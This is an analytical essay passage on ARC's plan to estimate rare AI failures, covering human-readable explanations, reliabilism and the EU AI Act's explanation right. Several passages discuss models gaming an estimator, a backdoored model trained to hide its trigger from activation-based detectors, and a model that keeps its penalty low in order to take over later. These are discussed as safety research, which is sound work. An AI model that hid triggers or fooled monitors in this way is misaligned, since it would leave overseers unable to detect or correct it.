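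The Alignment Research Center (ARC) admits that it has hardly worked on the mathematically well-defined function its plan needs for scoring a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world. ARC's overview describes this as the most neglected part of the agenda. The approach it presents as most plausible is an AI system that keeps its user safe, helps them learn, and leaves hard questions to their later judgment without manipulating that judgment. The system would also have to make the world good rather than merely make the user think it is, which is the same difficulty as in the diamond problem.

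Another commenter asked what would ensure that a property keeps its intended meaning from question to explanation to training. Christiano replied that ARC is currently explaining purely computational behaviour, for which the questions have exact meanings. The next stage would cover things that people can observe and define fairly easily. The difficult stage is to refer to something hidden, such as the presence of a diamond, which he suggests defining as whatever property causes the regularities that people observe. He has some ideas about why this should work but says they are "far from a complete story".

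The commenter responded that checking an answer differs from asking the right question. Suppose an explanation shows that part of a model reliably detects something labelled "diamond". That part might respond to real diamonds, pictures of diamonds, or whatever the people who labelled the training data called a diamond. A proof checker also can't tell whether a theorem states what people meant, but people can read the theorem and judge for themselves. No one can yet write a statement about a diamond in terms of a model's internal values. Christiano doesn't seem to have replied to this. His stages deal with the problem for chess, where the rules define a win, but leave it open for the diamond. Other readers' questions about long-term consequences, models that keep learning after release, and groups of interacting agents also seem to have gone unanswered.

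### Gaming the explanation

The commenter who asked about intended meaning also asked why a model that learns to look good in tests wouldn't learn to look good to the program that explains it. Christiano answered this objection most fully. Ordinary training can penalise only what a model does on the training inputs, so a model that behaves perfectly there gets a perfect score however it would behave elsewhere. A mechanistic estimate can include situations that never occur in training, so training can directly penalise reasoning that would lead the model to misbehave in them. ARC would also test any proposed method against an imagined model that seeks a low penalty only so it can take over later.

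This explains why good behaviour in training wouldn't be enough to fool the estimator, but it doesn't rule out other ways of fooling it. The answer assumes an estimator that stays accurate while training pushes against it, and ARC has no such estimator for trained networks.

In the backdoor tests, an earlier method that measures how far activations lie from their normal range scored 0.943 on the simple backdoor but only 0.660 on the model trained to hide its trigger. Keenan and colleagues' method was unaffected, but it doesn't use activations, which are what that model had learned to disguise. A harder test would train a model to keep its responses to weight changes looking normal. ARC's plan would put even more pressure on its estimator, because every training step would reward the model for lowering the estimate by any means.

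## What a person must be able to read

ARC's estimator would give people a number that they can read, deduced from an explanation that they can't. Whether such a judgement counts as human-readable depends on what a person has to be able to follow. The term can refer to at least five things:

- the whole explanation
- any part of the explanation that a person picks
- the program that reads the explanation
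- the question and the verdict
- an answer to any precise question that a person asks

A judgement can pass one of these tests and fail the others, so two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether it is readable.

### From the whole explanation to a single answer

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person could work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. The ten-weight network easily meets this definition. Lipton adds that no type of model is always simulatable, because a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

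It also matters whether the person wants to follow one prediction or all of them. A decision tree twenty yes-or-no questions deep can have a million endings, yet each prediction takes only twenty steps. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher of science Kathleen Creel objects to definitions of transparency that require only one traceable path. She asks whether a program would count as transparent if the only path anyone could follow led immediately to an error message. The objection is decisive for rare failures, because the failure may be at an ending nobody checked.

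Making an explanation shorter doesn't necessarily make it easier to read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a zip file, which takes up less space than the original but is no easier to understand.

Being able to follow any chosen part is roughly what Lipton calls decomposability, which requires every input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. He warns that these meanings can be fragile. In a simple model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also show who is old or has a weak immune system, so someone who read that weight alone could easily draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

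*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) adds that the parts have to combine into the whole. If researchers divide a network in the wrong places, they can describe every piece correctly and still not explain what the network does. Describing each piece as "a mathematical function" would also be true but useless. Gauderis and colleagues therefore require each description to be detailed enough for someone to rebuild the piece from it, to within a chosen error.

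The third test, being able to follow the program, is harder to match with Lipton's terms. His "algorithmic transparency" concerns the algorithm that trains a model. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training reaches a unique solution, but nobody can guarantee in advance that training a neural network will work on a new problem. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) follows Lipton's scheme but uses the same term for the steps from a model's input to its output. ARC's plan needs both kinds of transparency, because one algorithm produces the explanation and another reads it. Lipton's standard would require a guarantee about the first algorithm's output, which is much more than readable source code.

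Creel's three kinds of transparency are more useful for judging a program:

- Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm the program carries out.
- Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries it out.
- Run transparency means knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular data and hardware.

A person can have any of these without the others. Lean's maintainers knew which rules its kernel was supposed to apply, but the code that applied them contained a mistake. Creel describes how cosmologists compared two standard software packages and found coding errors that nobody in the field knew about. Pepper knew what his estimator was designed to do, but not that its largest component contributed almost nothing. Creel's example of the third kind is a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the data even if the software is perfect.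 An expert who has read the fifteen lines of pseudocode for cumulant propagation therefore has functional transparency, but still has to trust the working program and the machine.

Lipton's and Creel's categories are about how a system works, so they don't cover the question and the verdict. But the question and the verdict are the parts most people will see, and for a theorem, a non-specialist needs little else.

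Getting an answer to any precise question is closest to what Lipton calls post-hoc explanation. People explain their own decisions this way, although nobody can trace how their brains work. Creel describes a program called LIME that does something similar for a medical system. The system may weigh thousands of small factors to reach a diagnosis, and LIME gives the doctor a reason by fitting a simple formula to the system's behaviour on similar cases. The system never contained that reason in a form a person could understand, so a clear answer may still be a poor account of what the system did. ARC's estimator would answer a narrower range of questions. It could estimate how often a chess program attempts an illegal move, but it couldn't explain why the program chose a particular move, because that answer isn't a number.

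### What replaces reading

The table shows which parts a person can read in each case, and what people rely on where they can't.

| Case | Question | Explanation | Reader | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Yes | No; a kernel checks every step | Yes, the kernel | Yes: proved or not |
| Transformers that find the largest number | Yes | Mostly; worst-case bounds cover the rest | Yes, a program with a proof written for people | Yes: a minimum accuracy |
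| Ten-weight network | Yes | Yes | A person | Yes: an error rate |
| 432-weight network | Yes | Five neurons of sixteen; nothing replaces the rest | A person | In words only, with no accuracy estimate |
| Wide random networks | Yes | None needed | Yes; a score against sampling tests its approximations | Yes: an average output |
| Rare tokens from small language models | Yes | Example inputs, yes; fitted activations, no, only a score against sampling | Yes | Yes: a probability |
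| Labelled neurons or features in an audit | Yes, but open-ended | Any one label, but not all of them; experiments test the useful ones | A person, or an AI agent tested on planted behaviours | Yes: a finding in words |
| ARC's plan for catastrophes | In English, yes; as a detector, no, only trust in the detector | No; trust in the explaining algorithm | Probably, once one exists | Yes: a probability |

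People can read the verdict in every row, so a readable verdict doesn't show that the judgement is good. The substitutes for reading the explanation differ much more, in how well they protect people from a mistaken one. A kernel or a worst-case bound gives this protection, a score against sampling gives it only for common events, and trust in an explaining algorithm doesn't give it at all.

By contrast, a person can read all the existing explanations of the 432-weight network but can't deduce its accuracy from them. Readability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for getting a correct number. The last row is the weakest because it relies on trust in both the detector and the advice.

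### Believing a result that nobody can survey

Philosophers had already argued about a similar problem with computer simulations. In 2009 Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know everything about it that matters for justifying its result. The process is essentially opaque if human limits prevent the person from ever knowing all of this. Opacity therefore depends on what the person knows. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Durán and Formanek note that a program that prints "hello world" isn't opaque to someone who knows how the processor works.

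Durán and Formanek divide the problem into access and surveyability, the property that Tymoczko demanded of proofs. Access fails if a computer discards its intermediate steps before anyone can record them. Neural networks lack surveyability, because every step can be saved but there are too many for anyone to check.

Humphreys concluded in 2004 that computational science must stop insisting on transparency. But if people can't check the steps, they need some other reason to believe the result. Durán and Formanek find one in reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if nobody understands the process. The philosopher Alvin Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine, unlike a lucky one from a bad machine, makes it more likely that the next cup will be good too.

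Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism, and list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. It's easy to see how each would apply to ARC's estimator:

1. Verification and validation. Verification tests whether a program solves its equations correctly, which people could do for an estimator. Validation compares the results with the world, which works only for failures common enough to observe.
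2. Robustness analysis. Researchers see whether models built in different ways give the same result. Agreement means little if the models share a flaw, as Lean's kernels partly did.
3. A history of successes and failures. ARC's estimators have one for random networks but not for large trained ones.
4. Expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek consider this weak on its own.

Justifying a computed result can also lead to a regress. A simulation of where people choose to live may start from random positions, so its results are unreliable if the random-number generator is faulty. Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to justify the generator, but Durán and Formanek think a researcher who relies on it should be able to give reasons for trusting it. They admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. The chain for Fermat's theorem reaches a kernel that experts can read, while the one for ARC's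 estimate stops at the explaining algorithm.

Creel rejects treating opaque systems as mere instruments, because scientists often can check a computation only by looking inside it. The Large Hadron Collider detects 600 million particle collisions a second, and its software keeps about 100. When physicists considered using deep learning to choose which collisions to keep, some called the idea "a nightmare". A filter with an excellent record on known particles might discard every trace of an unknown one, and physicists could not detect the loss from that record.

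Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model that gives no explanations to an oracle. People can believe its predictions only for outside reasons, such as its past successes or what they know about its training. ARC's estimator would seem much the same to a user, even though it deduces its answer from an explanation. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why reliabilism is not enough*, argue that people already adopt reliabilism about machine learning without realizing it. They object partly on moral grounds, because a good record may justify believing a system's output but not what someone does to another person because of it.

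### A good record where nothing can be measured

According to *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025), Humphreys accepted a form of reliabilism but later objected that an error can be too rare to affect a system's success rate and still be serious enough to destroy confidence in it. One example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software tried to convert the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767, but the number was too large. The software came from Ariane 4, where flight conditions changed more slowly and it had always worked. It had also passed every test for Ariane 5.

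Durán replies that people should first find out whether such an error is random or systematic. If the error doesn't recur in a second run under the same conditions, it may have been bad luck, and the system may still be reliable. If it does recur, some evidence of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. For example, a face-recognition program may be reliable until people start wearing masks. Durán suggests stating the conditions under which a system is reliable and not trusting it outside them.

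This advice is sensible for face recognition, where people can observe the mistakes and update the conditions. It doesn't help much with catastrophes, because nobody can repeat an AI takeover to see whether it was bad luck. An estimator's stated conditions might also be "reliable for failure rates above one in a million", while developers want to use it for rates below that.

A simple calculation shows how little a record might help. Suppose that, before any tests, there is a 30% chance that an estimator works at every failure rate and a 30% chance that it works only at rates people can measure. In the remaining 40% of cases it is generally bad, and has a 1% chance of passing the tests by luck. If it passes, the chance that it works everywhere rises to

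$$\frac{0.30}{0.30+0.30+0.40\times0.01}\approx0.50.$$

Further successes can't raise this above 50%, because an estimator that works only at measurable rates would pass all the same tests.

For a more informative test, a developer could do as Wu and Hilton did and give an estimator a small budget, ask about events too rare to sample with it, and check the answers using a much larger budget. This measures how far the estimator can extrapolate. Cumulant propagation's accuracy didn't hold steady as the events got rarer. If another estimator's did, it would be reasonable to trust it somewhat beyond the tested range, at least for the same sort of failure, which might not include a trigger that a model deliberately hides.

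A proof checker's track record on short proofs extends much more easily to long ones. A 13-million-line proof uses the same kinds of steps as a ten-line proof, so if the checker's kernel handles each kind correctly, it will handle the long proof too. People know this because they understand how the kernel works. A track record can therefore justify trust in untested cases if someone can explain why they resemble the tested ones.

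That is a strong reason for people to be able to read the estimator and to have some guarantee about the advice. Anyone who trusts an estimator on rare catastrophes just because it did well on common failures is making an assumption that ARC refuses to make about networks.

### Noticing that the question was wrong

People choose the quantity that an estimator estimates, and sometimes the most useful discovery is that they should have chosen a different one. Lipton describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This was correct for the data, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. But if a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have received less of the care that had lowered their risk.

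A perfect estimate of the model's accuracy on past patients would not have revealed the problem, but a doctor who read that asthma lowers the risk of death would probably have seen it at once. Lipton thinks demands for interpretability generally arise in cases like this, where the measure a model is trained on doesn't capture everything people care about.

The doctor needs to read only the one part of the model that matters. Someone can read all of a few dozen rules, but with two million neuron poles, people might never look at the one that matters, even if they could understand any of them. An AI system could search for suspicious parts and show them to a person, but it would need some idea of what a doctor would find suspicious.

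Under ARC's plan, people can still revise a question. They can change the detector, and they may notice that an estimate is surprisingly high or low. But an estimate that looks fine gives them no reason to reconsider the question, and in the pneumonia case the accuracy would have looked fine.

### Finding a repair

An engineer can't tell from a failure rate what to fix. If an estimator had put the chance of losing Ariane 5 at 90%, engineers would presumably have stopped the launch, but they would still have had to find the faulty conversion. Durán says formal verification of the software would have detected it.

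Repairing a failure doesn't always require understanding it, though. ARC's training scheme could remove a failure that nobody understands. Deep learning has often advanced without such understanding. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) distinguishes scientific understanding from reliable performance and argues that the field has advanced mainly by trying things and keeping what performs well.

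A lower estimate after training doesn't establish that the repair worked, because training may have made the model safer or may have exploited a flaw in the estimator. A readable description of the failure provides a separate check. People who know what triggers the failure can try the trigger again after training, and if they know which neurons hold dangerous knowledge, they can check whether that knowledge is gone or only hidden.

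Readable descriptions can also lead to the wrong repair. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn that a network may contain information it never uses. Language models, for example, can represent grammatical properties that their task doesn't require. Even when a component matters, switching it off may have misleading effects, because other components can partly take over. Hu and colleagues compare this to zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region.

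An engineer who switches off a neuron labelled "deception" and sees no change can't tell whether the label was wrong, the network never used the neuron, or other neurons compensated. Hu and colleagues recommend saying exactly what a component is supposed to do, predicting which later values should change and which should stay the same, and then testing those predictions. A person or another program must be able to derive the predictions from the description, so a one-word label may be too vague.

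### Answering to the people affected

Someone harmed by an AI system may want to know why it produced its output, even if the system is very accurate. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a company or public body bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

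The current status of this right is awkward because many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems have been postponed. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and delayed them. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and insurance pricing. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* give the same month.

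Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, so the right seems to have formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed Section 1. An applicant refused a loan today may therefore find the right hard to use before December 2027. Even after that, according to The Legal 500, many systems already on the market will fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly.

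Article 86 requires an explanation of one decision to one person, which is much smaller than an explanation of a whole network. Suppose an estimator showed that a credit model wrongly refuses only one applicant in 10,000. A bank and its regulator would find that useful, but a refused applicant could be that one in 10,000 and would not learn from the figure why the model refused them.

Durán describes a patient, Kathryn, whom the program NarxCare flagged as a likely drug abuser. Her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name, and the program counted them as hers. If someone had told her which prescriptions raised her score, she could have corrected the mistake quickly. Because the mistake was in her data, she needed what Creel calls run transparency, not an understanding of the program's code or weights.

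Lipton argues that an explanation is useful for contesting a decision only if its claims could be shown to be false and the decision could then be changed. He adds that it's unclear how anyone could prove that an explanation is correct and not just soothing. A bank could give every rejected applicant a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the model's calculation. So even a short explanation written for one person is useful for this purpose only if a person or program can check it against what the model did.

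Article 86 wouldn't help people worried about an AI takeover, since there would be no individual decision to explain. It also doesn't cover systems that help run critical infrastructure. But people who might suffer a catastrophe have good reason to ask a developer what its detector counts as catastrophic and what failure rate it considers acceptable. The developer can give the failure rate as a number. If the detector is a team of language models, the developer's only answer about what counts as catastrophic may be the instructions it gave the models.
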